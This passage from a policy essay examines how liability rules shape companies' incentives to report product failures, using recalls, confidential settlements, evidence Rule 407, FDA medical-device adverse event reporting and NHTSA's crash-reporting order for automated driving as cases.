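Records pose a similar problem, because a regulator can impose the penalty only if it proves that the company knew about the harm, and the best proof is usually the company's own files. Without them, the company's cost of staying silent may return to 3.6. A penalty for not reporting works better if companies must also keep logs and, for serious risks, run specified checks.

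### Recalls and withdrawals

A recall is a public form of reporting, and lawsuits can follow it. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and early studies soon hinted at a heart risk. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004 after a further study confirmed the risk, and thousands of lawsuits followed. *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar, 2005) describes another case, Bayer's cholesterol drug Baycol. Nobody had sued over Baycol before its recall, although the label already carried a warning. Within a year of the recall, there were nearly 15,000 lawsuits.

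Ben-Shahar argues that companies withdraw products too rarely and too late because a withdrawal prompts past victims to claim. Suppose a company has sold 100 units of a product and could sell 100 more at a profit of 4 each. It then learns privately that each unit causes harm of 10. Because this exceeds the 4 at which buyers value a unit, the company should stop selling. The company is strictly liable, but not every victim will connect the injury with the product. If the company withdraws the product, all 100 past victims make the connection and claim.

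| Share of victims who claim without a withdrawal | Result of selling on | Result of withdrawing | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1,600 | −1,000 | Withdraw |
| 80% | −1,200 | −1,000 | Withdraw |
| 60% | −800 | −1,000 | Sell on |
| 40% | −400 | −1,000 | Sell on |

In the 60% case, the company keeps selling the product only because withdrawing it would lead the other 40 past victims to file claims. Without those claims, withdrawal would cost 600 and be the better choice. A company that would not withdraw the product whatever it found has no reason to pay for a better study.

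The problem grows with the number of past users. A developer that discovers a fault in its agent after a week has few earlier victims to alert, but after two years it may have thousands. Because heart attacks and similar injuries have many causes, Ben-Shahar also expects a recall to attract claims from people the product did not injure.

Ben-Shahar recommends reducing liability after a recall and warns that multiplying damages would make matters worse. In the example, whether it does depends on how many victims would claim without a recall. Doubling all damages raises the advantage of continuing to sell the product from 600 to 800 if 40% would claim, but removes it if 60% would. Reducing damages after a recall also leaves past victims with less compensation, and Ben-Shahar acknowledges that, within the model, consumers lose more from this than they gain from fewer injuries.

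Recalls can be too rare even when every victim gets full compensation. *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (Spier, 2011) begins with a recall that worked. In 2000, the retailer Williams-Sonoma learned that a small gas grill it had sold was dangerous, though nobody had been hurt. It contacted nearly 1,000 customers and offered to refund the $200 price and add a $50 gift certificate. Customers returned all but two of the grills, and the company won public praise.

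In Spier's model, customers under strict liability have no safety reason to return a product, because the company will pay for any injury. The company therefore has to buy the product back. Suppose 100 customers value a grill at amounts spread evenly between 20 and 120, and each grill will cause an expected harm of 100 if its owner keeps using it. The 80 customers who value the grill at less than 100 should stop using it. But the company saves the most by offering 60 per grill, which only 40 customers accept.

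This offer saves the company 1,600, while society gains 2,400, because many customers who return a grill valued it at less than 60. If contacting everyone costs 2,000, the company does nothing, although even its low offer would have been worthwhile for society.

Spier finds that a duty to warn does better in theory. Under this rule, the company is liable only if it failed to give a warning that was worth its cost. Customers who receive the warning know that they will bear any later harm, so the right 80 stop using the grill. To apply the rule, a court must know the risk, the cost of contacting customers and how much they value the product, which Spier admits is a heroic assumption. More than 30 US states had nevertheless adopted some version of the duty. Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, use a simpler model with moderate legal costs and also rank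 the duty to warn first, strict liability second and no liability last.

A duty to warn also spreads more knowledge than strict liability does, because a useful warning has to describe the danger. Under strict liability, a company can buy a product back without explaining what is wrong with it. Developers of hosted AI systems may not need a buyback, because they can often change the system for every customer at once without telling anyone. That prevents further harm from the system, but other developers whose systems have the same fault don't learn about it.

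### Buying silence

Even when a victim sues, the company can stop others from learning about the case. The victim may obtain internal tests, messages and logs through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The two sides may then settle on condition that these documents, the allegations and the payment stay secret.

In *Secrecy and Safety*, Daughety and Reinganum (2005) model a firm that adopts a technology without knowing how safe it is. The firm sells its product, learns about the technology's safety from customers' complaints, and then either keeps the technology or pays to replace it. Confidential settlements prevent injured customers from sharing what they learned, so fewer of them can prove that the product injured them. The firm therefore pays less for injuries and keeps technologies that it would have replaced if its settlements had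 been open.

The size of this effect depends on whether the people hurt are customers or strangers. Suppose a new technology is safe in 80% of uses on average, and replacing the old one costs 10 per customer. Each injury does 100 in harm, and settling a claim costs the two sides 50 in total. If 80% of injured customers can prove their case, the firm replaces the old technology when it is less than about 73% safe. If confidentiality cuts that share to 20%, the cut-off falls only to about 71%. The change is small because customers anticipate the risk and pay less for the product, so the firm bears the cost of the harm either way. Harm to strangers doesn't lower the price in this way, so the firm bears only the harm they can prove.

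Confidentiality lowers the average safety of the products sold even if it does not weaken anyone's legal case. Buyers cannot observe safety and distrust the high price of a safer product, so safer products sell less. A firm may therefore prefer openness if an auditor can cheaply verify that the firm is open. But if secrecy causes enough claims to fail, the firm will choose secrecy even when the audit is free.

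*Informational externalities in settlement bargaining* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2002) points out that the first victim can also charge the company for silence. Suppose nine other people have each suffered a harm of 10, and publicity would raise each one's chance of tracing it to the company from 0.3 to 1. Keeping the first case quiet saves the company 9 × 0.7 × 10 = 63 on average. It can therefore pay the first victim far more than 10 and still save money, while the other nine are less likely to be compensated.

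*Illuminating Secrecy* reports that defenders of confidential settlements argue they help the parties reach agreement, save the courts' time and prevent frivolous copycat claims. Daughety and Reinganum also cite the protection of trade secrets and personal information. A settlement could keep those details and the payment secret but still let the claimant give the facts of the failure to a regulator. The regulator would learn from the case, but the company would lose some of the secrecy it had been paying for.

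### Records and repairs as evidence

Discovery can discourage companies from writing things down, which fits the earlier evidence of companies suppressing forensic findings after cyberattacks. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Subsequent Remedial Measures Rule* notes that claimants in some US states can obtain accident investigation reports unless a legal privilege covers them. This gives companies a reason to have lawyers run the investigation, which may keep the findings from the engineers who need them.

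US law gives more protection to repairs. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant may not use a later safety measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule allows such evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes it (Counsel Stack, *Federal Rules of Evidence*). Chao and Santos (2019), in *How Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures Matters*, write that one justification for the rule is to keep hindsight from swaying juries, but they report that claimants often get around it.

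Under Rule 407, a rental company suing Railway over the PocketOS deletion could not use the new 48-hour delay to prove that the old interface was carelessly designed. But the rule does not cover the delay that Railway's dashboard already had, so the rental company could still use that to argue that Railway knew of a safer design.

The rule covers only measures taken after the event that injured the claimant, according to the official note on the 1997 amendment, reproduced in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010). Suppose a developer fixes a fault in March but leaves the old version running for some customers. If the old version injures someone in May, that person may use the March repair as evidence. This encourages developers to update all customers, but it penalises a gradual roll-out.

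The 1997 amendment also settled that Rule 407 applies to claims about defective products. McQuillan (2023) explains in *Limiting Limited Liability* that courts still disagree about whether the rule excludes evidence of a repair only when the repair responded to the kind of injury the claimant suffered. In a case about a cooling device that had damaged a patient's foot, a federal appeals court excluded evidence of a later change to the warning label and called the maker's motive irrelevant. A federal trial court in Ohio, in a case about hernia implants, instead required a causal link between the injury and the later measure.

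McQuillan prefers the Ohio approach because otherwise a company could exclude evidence of almost anything it did after the injury. But it gives less protection to a developer that improves its system for general reasons than to one that reacts to a particular accident.

The rule usually does not protect the investigation behind a repair, because courts generally do not treat post-accident reviews and studies as remedial measures, according to vLex's *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*. A company can therefore fix a fault with relatively little legal risk, but a written explanation of the fault, which other developers need more than the fix, may help someone sue.

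States differ in what evidence they exclude. According to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, courts there have extended the exclusion for subsequent remedial measures to the results of a defendant's own accident investigation. This makes it safer for companies to investigate and record failures. Texas makes it riskier to tell customers about a defect in writing, because a manufacturer's written notice to a buyer is admissible to prove the defect under the Texas Rules of Evidence's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect*.

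Ben-Shahar suggests that Rule 407 could also reduce the surge in claims after a recall. If juries may not treat the recall as an admission of fault, people with no other proof are less likely to sue. But the recall still alerts victims who do have proof. Keeping a company's report out of court makes claims less likely to succeed, but victims are still more likely to trace their harm to the company than they were before it reported the problem.

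## Medical devices: mandatory reports that the public can read

Makers of medical devices in the United States must report serious failures to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes most of the reports. Many injured patients can also sue. This system has produced decades of data on how well companies obey a reporting duty and how lawyers and competitors use the reports.

### Who reports what

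The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* lists the main duties:

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline after learning of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | FDA | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | Events that call for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | FDA | 5 working days |
| Hospital | Deaths | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
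| Hospital | Serious injuries | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

The rules for hospitals also cover nursing homes and outpatient clinics, but not doctors' offices. Doctors and patients may report if they wish. Manufacturers file more than 95% of the reports, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025).

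Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, a manufacturer must report once it has information that "reasonably suggests" its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It does not have to establish the cause first. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The duty therefore covers near misses, unlike the reporting duty in the European Union's AI Act. Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions.

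Device law also requires manufacturers to keep a file of complaints and evaluate each one to decide whether they must file a report with the FDA. This makes it harder for a company to avoid learning about failures by not looking for them, though it can still miss failures that nobody complains about.

### Counts without exposure data

The FDA puts the reports in a free, searchable database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Galasso and Luo counted 10.7 million reports in it from 1997 to 2020, of which 35% involved serious injuries and 1.5% involved deaths. A reader can look up a manufacturer or a type of device and see what went wrong. But according to MedTech Dive, many reports leave out details, and manufacturers often file deaths as injuries or malfunctions.

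MAUDE also has no data on how often each device is used. Suppose it contains 2,000 reports about one infusion pump and 200 about another. If hospitals used the first pump 10 million times and the second 500,000 times, the first has 200 reports per million uses and the second has 400. A patient who saw only the number of reports would choose the second pump, despite its higher rate of reports.

### Which reports stay out of court

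Under the U.S. Code, nobody may use a report from a hospital, its staff or a doctor in a civil case between private parties, unless whoever made the report knew it was false. The FDA also may not name the hospital, with narrow exceptions.

The protection does not extend to manufacturers' own reports, although Galasso and Luo describe it in a footnote as covering mandatory reports generally. MD+DI's *The Admissibility of Medical Device Reports in Civil Litigation* notes that several courts have admitted adverse event reports as evidence, though companies can still ask a judge to exclude them on other grounds. Hospitals and manufacturers worry that jurors will mistake early, speculative reports for scientific findings, according to ECRI's *Medical Device Reporting*.

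One injury can produce two reports with different legal status. A hospital tells the manufacturer that a pump has injured a patient, and the manufacturer then files its own report with the FDA. The patient's lawyer cannot use the hospital's report, but may be able to use the manufacturer's.

### Late reports

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) measures how promptly companies report adverse events by comparing the date the manufacturer said it had learned of each event with the date the FDA received the report. It covers 4,432,548 initial reports from 3,028 manufacturers, received between September 2019 and December 2022.

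| Time from learning of the event to reporting it | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days (on time) | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Missing or invalid dates | 685,094 | 15.5% |

At least 14% of the reports were late, and the figure would be 29% if all those without a valid date were late too. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* counts the undated reports in its figure of over 1.2 million late reports. The late reports covered 1,004 deaths. Among reports with valid dates, manufacturers submitted 22.4% of those on high-risk devices late, compared with 6.9% for low-risk devices. Nearly two thirds of all the reports concerned malfunctions, so a legal duty to report can produce millions of reports of near misses.

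Three manufacturers accounted for 54.8% of the late reports: Becton Dickinson for 25.2%, Medtronic for 19.5% and Dentsply for 10.1%. Thirteen devices also accounted for more than half of the late reports.

Everhart and colleagues suggest that manufacturers may report late because they are knowingly withholding bad news or because they need time to verify an event and collect the details. Verification could explain a delay of a few weeks, but two thirds of the late reports arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. The law also makes no exception for verification.

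Late reports also tended to arrive in large batches. Schneider describes a glucose monitor that accounted for 7% of all late reports. Its on-time reports came in steadily, but all its late ones reached the FDA in the month the company recalled the device. If the company had been holding reports back, it would have had less reason to do so once the recall had alerted patients. But the recall may also have led staff to search old complaints and find some they should have reported.

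BD gave MedTech Dive an explanation of the second kind. It said that after an inspection in March 2020, it reviewed 2 million service records dating back to 2018 and found events it had not reported. By this account, BD had the information in its files but had not recognised what it meant. Philips's case looks worse. In 2021 the company recalled more than 15 million breathing machines and ventilators because foam inside them was breaking down. According to an investigation by ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, it had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA.

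Everhart and colleagues want the FDA to send warning letters and follow them with enforcement. They also suggest a public list of the manufacturers with the most late reports. If BD's account is right, a company would top that list because it had searched its old records, while one that never searched would look punctual. Inspecting service records avoids this problem because it also catches companies that have not looked. But inspections require staff, and the FDA's device centre laid off about 180 people in February 2025, though it later took some back. In AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025), Everhart said the cuts would very likely fall hardest on the monitoring of devices already in use.

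The study covers only reports that the FDA eventually received and relies on dates the manufacturers supplied. Nobody knows how many events companies never reported.

### Twenty years of unpublished reports

For two decades, the FDA kept millions of device reports out of public view. In the 1990s, about 15 staff members had to review thousands of reports a month. In July 1997 the agency wrote to manufacturers in 12 product categories, including breast implants and mechanical heart valves, and offered to let them send a summary every three months instead of a separate report on each event. The first summaries arrived in late 1999. The FDA later explained that it did not add them to MAUDE because their format did not fit the database.

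This programme, called Alternative Summary Reporting, grew to 102 product categories and 5.8 million reports. MAUDE received 8.2 million in the same period, so about 41% of the combined total was hidden. Many doctors and safety experts had never heard of the programme. *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Cunningham and Kao, 2025) adds that sales representatives could omit the hidden events when describing a device's safety record.

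The FDA began winding down the programme in 2017. Kaiser Health News revealed its existence in March 2019, and in June the agency closed it and released the old reports. The number of known events rose sharply for surgical staplers and dental implants but hardly changed for pacemakers.

Since 2018, some manufacturers have again been able to send quarterly summaries under a new voluntary programme for malfunctions.

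### What lawsuits do to new devices

The hidden reports let economists compare what happens when lawyers can and cannot read about a device's failures. Galasso and Luo used them in their study of device lawsuits, first released in 2024. The study follows 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 in 2,089 product categories, such as pulmonary valves. For each company, category and year, it records whether the company applied to the FDA to sell a new device and whether it faced mass litigation over its existing ones.

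The lawsuits come from multidistrict litigation, a procedure in which one federal judge handles the early stages of many similar cases. The data include 37 of these proceedings, with 215,483 individual cases against 16 of the companies. The data omit smaller suits in state courts, but Galasso and Luo estimate that there are few of them.

The basic comparison is between years with and without litigation for the same company in the same category. It adjusts for industry-wide changes in a given year and, in most versions, for the number of adverse event reports.

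| Outcome | Change during litigation |
|---|---|
| Defendant's yearly chance of applying to sell a new device in the category | Down from 37% to about 22% |
| The same chance for other companies in the category | Down by about 6 percentage points |
| Defendant's applications in closely related categories | No significant change |
| Defendant's applications elsewhere in the same medical specialty | Up by about 5 percentage points |
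| Defendant's patents | No fall, and possibly a rise |
| Defendant's yearly chance of filing a safety-related patent in the field | Up by about 3 percentage points |

Defendants introduced new devices about 40% less often, and a typical proceeding lasts around seven years. Applications recovered from about the second year after the proceeding ended. The damage did not spread beyond the litigated categories, so it was narrower than when suppliers stopped supplying implant makers.

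Applications fell soon after the litigation began and stayed low until it ended, however long it lasted. Galasso and Luo infer from this timing that companies wait for the case to end, rather than just needing time to develop safer devices. They infer that companies wait partly because they fear that claimants will use a redesign as evidence that the old product was defective. Rule 407 protects companies only partly, because it does not cover claimants who were injured after the redesign. Companies keep patenting new designs in the meantime, but doctors and patients wait years to find out how those designs perform.

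The devices that did appear seem to have been safer. The share of later reports that involved death or injury was 21 percentage points lower for devices introduced during litigation and 47 points lower for those introduced afterwards. An injury rate would be stronger evidence, but Galasso and Luo lacked the exposure data to calculate one. The share also falls if companies report more minor faults, or if doctors stop using the devices on their sickest patients.

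### Do public reports lead to lawsuits?

A company might face lawsuits and stop introducing products for the same reason, such as bad press. Galasso and Luo therefore looked for influences on litigation that had little to do with a company's plans for new devices. The first was whether reports were public.

An extra 1,000 public reports on a company's devices in one category was associated with a 0.4 percentage point increase in its chance of facing litigation that year, which is as large as the average chance across the sample. An extra 1,000 hidden reports was associated with no increase. Lawyers search MAUDE for products to sue over and for possible clients, and an insurer quoted by Galasso and Luo warns that companies may settle many weak claims to avoid the cost and publicity of fighting them.

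The hidden reports might have led to fewer lawsuits than the public ones even if the FDA had published them. The FDA did not allow manufacturers to use summaries for deaths or for some serious injuries, and it had chosen the first 12 categories because their problems were already well known. But 39% of the hidden reports involved injuries or deaths, close to the share in MAUDE, and the result holds without those 12 categories. Lawsuits also probably lead to some of the public reports that seem to predict them, because a manufacturer may have to report an injury it learns about from a lawsuit.

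Galasso and Luo also used access to the hidden programme to estimate how litigation affects new products. Companies that sold devices in the original 12 categories in the late 1990s had received the FDA's letter, so they were more likely to know that they could send summaries. The estimate again shows a fall in new products, but the fall is impossibly large, because the chance of an application drops by more than 100 percentage points. The estimate supports the direction of the main result but is little help in judging its size.

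None of these studies shows that fear of lawsuits makes companies report less. Industry insiders told Galasso and Luo that companies used the summaries to save work and that hiding serious events was not a common motive. In line with this, companies sent fewer summaries when more of their events were serious. Everhart and colleagues' data begin three months after the programme closed, so the data cannot show whether companies reported more slowly after losing the private channel. Manufacturers filed more than a million reports a year in a public database even though claimants' lawyers read it, but the law required them to report. A voluntary system with the same publicity might receive far fewer reports.

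Keeping manufacturers' reports out of court would not stop lawyers from using MAUDE to find clients. At least as of 2018, the European Union collected device reports without publishing them, which kept the reports from lawyers but also from doctors and other manufacturers.

### When federal approval blocks state claims

Galasso and Luo's second source of variation is the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). The riskiest devices need premarket approval from the FDA, for which the manufacturer must provide scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective. Most others need only clearance, for which the manufacturer must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Court held that premarket approval prevents patients from suing under state law over features that the FDA has reviewed, usually the design. Lawyers call this federal preemption.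 The decision did not give makers of cleared devices the same protection.

Preemption works like immunity for companies whose device passes a demanding test, but they must still report failures after the device goes on sale. The argument for preemption is that the FDA's experts have weighed the device's benefits to all patients, whereas a jury sees one person the device hurt.

After the 2008 decision, the chance of litigation fell by 3.1 percentage points for approved devices, compared with cleared devices that had attracted many adverse event reports. Some lawsuits continued because patients could still argue, for example, that a company had made a sound design badly. Before the decision, litigation reduced a company's chance of applying to sell a new approved device by 12 percentage points. Afterward, litigation was no longer associated with fewer new products. Galasso and Luo suggest that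 claims about manufacturing errors give companies less reason to hold back new designs.

They did not examine whether companies reported more openly once patients could no longer sue over designs, as the theory in the last section would predict, or whether approved devices became less safe. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) studies the opposite change, in which the FDA relaxed its rules for some established device types. Severe adverse events did not increase overall, and they fell where companies faced more liability. Rogers reads this as a sign that liability and technical standards can partly replace review before sale. If so, a legislature that grants immunity in return for approval has to rely more on the quality of the review.

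### What competitors learned

The release of the hidden reports in 2019 also let companies read about one another's failures. Cunningham and Kao compared product categories that had at least one hidden report with all the others, before and after the release. Applications to sell new devices fell by 19% in the categories with hidden reports. The result held when they left out the products that the COVID-19 pandemic had affected most.

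They then asked whether companies were reacting to the exposure of their own failures or to news about their competitors. Companies began to lose the ability to hide their own reports in 2017, when the wind-down started, but could not read their competitors' reports until 2019. Companies with hidden reports cut their applications after the wind-down started. The larger overall fall came after competitors' reports became readable, and was mainly a response to them. Applications also fell in categories that had no hidden reports but used related technology.

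Companies that had sold devices in the exposed categories tended to move their research elsewhere. Newcomers introduced devices that were more novel and, judging by related patents, safer. A company ignores this benefit to others when it decides whether to report. The findings also show that useful lessons can reduce the number of new products, if companies learn that a type of device is riskier than they thought.

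Fear of lawsuits may still explain part of the fall. If a competitor's reports reveal a common fault, lawyers can look for the same fault in every similar device. The fall occurred among cleared devices but not among those with premarket approval. Cunningham and Kao attribute this difference to cleared devices varying more in quality, because the FDA examines them less closely. But cleared devices are also the ones that preemption does not protect, so fear of lawsuits would produce the same pattern.

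### Reports about AI-enabled devices

MAUDE contains few reports about AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) counted 943 adverse event reports for 823 AI-enabled devices that the FDA allowed onto the market between 2010 and 2023, an average of just over one each. An earlier paper, *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device*, found 215 reports on medical software from 2015 to 2019, when MAUDE received 5.1 million reports on all devices.

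These devices may do little harm, or hospitals may not use them much, and without exposure data nobody can tell which. People may also not notice the failures. A nurse can see that an infusion pump has stopped, but when a program that reads scans overlooks a tumour, the doctor may overlook it too. The patient may learn of the cancer a year later without knowing that software had read the first scan. Even if someone makes the connection, one missed tumour does not prove a malfunction, because a program that finds 95% of tumours will miss one in 20 when it works as designed. The manufacturer has to report a possible harm only once it learns of it, so failures that nobody recognises never reach MAUDE.

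The reports that do arrive are hard to sort by cause. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2026 study, matched AI-enabled devices to MAUDE reports published up to August 2024 and grouped the problems into 27 standard categories. One category covers both AI systems and ordinary programs. Another developer would need to know whether a model made a wrong prediction or a coding error caused a crash, and the category does not distinguish between them.

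More mandatory reports would not reveal failures that no one notices. Everhart and colleagues recommend recording each device's identification number in health records and insurance claims, so that researchers can look for harm themselves. If a hospital recorded which program had read each scan, researchers could compare the program's results with later diagnoses. They would find missed tumours that no one had reported, and the number of scans would give them the exposure data that MAUDE lacks.

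## Automated driving in the United States: crash reports backed by penalties

A car crash is much easier to notice than a missed tumour, but outsiders often cannot tell whether software was driving. Before 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, learned of crashes involving automation mainly from the news, the police or companies that volunteered the information. In June 2021 it issued a Standing General Order that requires named companies to report these crashes. Companies that fail to report can be fined.

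### Who reports, and when

The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least under some conditions, as in a robotaxi. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot or Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. According to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), NHTSA served the first order on 108 companies, including carmakers, software firms and ride-hailing companies. The list of companies had 106 names in 2026. Drivers and private owners are not required to report crashes.

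A company must consider reporting any crash on a public road if the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current deadlines:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or someone taken to hospital | 5 days | 5 days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
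| Airbag deployed | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage only | 15th of the next month, except for some minor crashes | No report |

The time limit for reporting starts when the company receives "notice" of the crash from any source, such as a signal from the vehicle, a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit. The company must then report the crash even if it has not verified the facts. Liability therefore contributes directly to crash reporting, because a company may first learn of a crash when a victim sues.

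Jones Day's *Hands Off No More* (2021) puts the original penalty for late, incomplete or untruthful reports at up to $22,992 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $115 million for a related series of violations. The limits have since risen to $27,874 a day and about $139 million. At the current rate, a company that withheld one report for a year could owe about $10 million.

### What the public can read

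NHTSA posts the reports online and updates them monthly. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists what the files contain, including the company, the vehicle model, the type of road, what the vehicle hit and a written narrative of the crash. The agency removes personal information, the exact date and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number.

Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. They must mark the specific words in the narrative that they want to hide and send a justification, but the information stays hidden until the agency's chief counsel rules on the request. Other developers would most want to read these three items, because a record that a robotaxi hit a parked car at night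 is of little use without an account of what the software did.

The order does not keep reports out of court, which gives companies a reason to keep the narrative short.

### The 2025 amendment and the 2026 renewal

The third amendment took effect on June 16, 2025. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains the main changes:

| Requirement | Before | Since June 2025 |
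|---|---|---|
| First report of the most serious crashes | Within 1 day | Within 5 days |
| Update to that report | Within 10 days | The next month, and only if important facts change |
| Level 2 crash in which a vehicle was towed but nobody was hurt and no airbag deployed | Report | No report |
| Minor damage involving automated driving | Report every crash | Report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the vehicle crashed alone or struck something |
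| Month without a crash | Report that there were none | No report |
| Crash known to several companies | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different facts |

Companies had complained that the one-day deadline forced them to keep staff on call on weekends and led to mistakes. NHTSA agreed to drop the deadline, partly because its follow-up often began several days later and companies usually contacted the agency directly about the worst crashes.

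The change to the reporting of minor crashes may lose more information. If a robotaxi brakes for no good reason and another car bumps it from behind, causing $800 of damage, the company does not have to report the crash, even though the robotaxi's braking caused it. NHTSA accepts that automation can contribute to crashes in which another vehicle hits the automated one, but it found that reports of minor collisions rarely led to action.

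In 2026 NHTSA had to seek renewed approval for its reporting rules from the White House budget office, which reviews the paperwork that federal agencies impose. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, left the rules unchanged and put the annual burden at 19,208 hours, down 39% from 31,319. Abolished tasks account for 5,639 hours of the 12,111-hour reduction. The rest comes from fewer duplicate reports, more experienced staff and better estimates, so companies' actual workload may have fallen by less.

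Both totals are forecasts. The new one assumes 9,574 reports a year at two hours each, including 5,425 first reports about automated driving and 3,704 about Level 2. But NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving and 787 involving Level 2 from mid-June to the end of 2025. At that pace, a full year would bring about 950 involving automated driving and 1,450 involving Level 2. Although the forecast allows for growth and NHTSA described its Level 2 figure as a high-end estimate, the forecast is still far above that pace.

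Even at 19,208 hours, labour would cost the whole industry about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $250 a report. A single lawsuit or recall can cost far more, so the paperwork is unlikely to be a company's main reason for keeping quiet. Between June 2025 and July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up with companies on these reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The agency is now preparing a rule that would make the reporting duty permanent.

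### Two complaints about the order

The product-testing organisation Consumer Reports (2026) supported the renewal but objected to redacted narratives, arguing that what happens in a crash on a public road should rarely count as a trade secret. It also wanted to change the definition of notice. A carmaker that does not collect crash data from its vehicles may never receive notice and so has nothing to report, even if it uses other data from the same vehicles to improve its product. Consumer Reports proposed that any company technically able to monitor its vehicles be required to find reportable crashes.

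NHTSA kept the definition, replying that notice already includes information from any source. That is true, but it does not help when no information reaches the company.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, objected to continuing the order in its current form. It argued that NHTSA counts only the time spent on reports, but carmakers must also check every crash they hear about to see whether it qualifies. Its members' data from an older reporting programme showed about 18,000 claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022. If each took half an hour to check, that would add 9,000 hours to NHTSA's estimate. The work will also grow, since about half of new vehicles in the 2025 model year offered hands-on Level 2 steering assistance.

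The carmakers wanted to end Level 2 reporting, arguing that the driver remains in control and that NHTSA already receives owners' complaints and other reports. NHTSA refused because Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations. The carmakers also asked NHTSA to cut the 30-second window to five seconds, as in a United Nations regulation that European countries use. A five-second window would exclude a crash in which the driver took over after the system steered badly, then lost control ten seconds later. NHTSA kept the 30-second window to cover such crashes and those in which drivers are confused about whether the system is on.

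The carmakers' strongest point is that crash counts without miles driven cannot show whether a feature is safe. NHTSA declined to collect mileage because it uses the order to detect defects early, not to rank companies. It can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. Unlike the FDA, it also declined to collect reports of near misses, because of the reporting burden.

### Why better data can make a fleet look worse

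A carmaker can go weeks without learning of a fatal crash involving its own driver-assistance system. On March 3, 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise, the company's hands-free driving system, hit a stationary car on a Philadelphia motorway at about 72 miles per hour, and two people died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found that the Ford began an automatic emergency call about two seconds later. The call went through after about seven minutes and included the state of the airbags and seat belts, but not whether driver assistance was on. Ford learned of the crash a month later, when investigators contacted it, and then filed its report.

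A week before that crash, another Ford using BlueCruise killed a driver in San Antonio. The Ford was enrolled in a data programme that recorded whether its driver was watching the road. The programme captured two warnings to its driver, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and took its last sample 6 seconds before impact. According to Consumer Reports, Ford learned of the crash two weeks later from a social media post. NTSB concluded that Ford's data programmes did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deployment. It also concluded that carmakers differed in how many crashes they reported and how they learned of them.

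A carmaker that receives an automatic signal whenever an airbag deploys will report more crashes than one that waits for customers to call. The following invented example compares two such companies:

| | Carmaker with automatic crash signals | Carmaker relying on customers |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with Level 2 on | 200 million | 100 million |
| Reportable crashes | 100 | 80 |
| Share the company learns of | 95% | 25% |
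| Reports filed | 95 | 20 |
| Reports per million miles | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The number of reports makes the first carmaker look almost five times as dangerous. Adjusting for miles driven still makes it look more than twice as dangerous, although its actual crash rate is lower. NHTSA therefore needs data on both miles driven and how many crashes each company misses. It could estimate the missed crashes by checking police records for crashes that a carmaker should have reported. The agency already checks police reports, news stories and complaints for missing reports, but it does not publish a detection rate for each company.

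Robotaxi companies can detect crashes much more easily, since they run their own fleets and their vehicles carry many cameras and sensors. This is one reason not to compare the 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving with the 787 involving Level 2. Two other reasons are that the duty to report is broader for automated driving and that Level 2 systems are on millions of privately owned vehicles.

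The current rules may discourage carmakers from improving crash detection. A company that detects more crashes must file more reports, and the public may read them as evidence that its cars have become more dangerous. Requiring every carmaker to detect airbag deployments would remove that disadvantage.

### What Waymo publishes by choice

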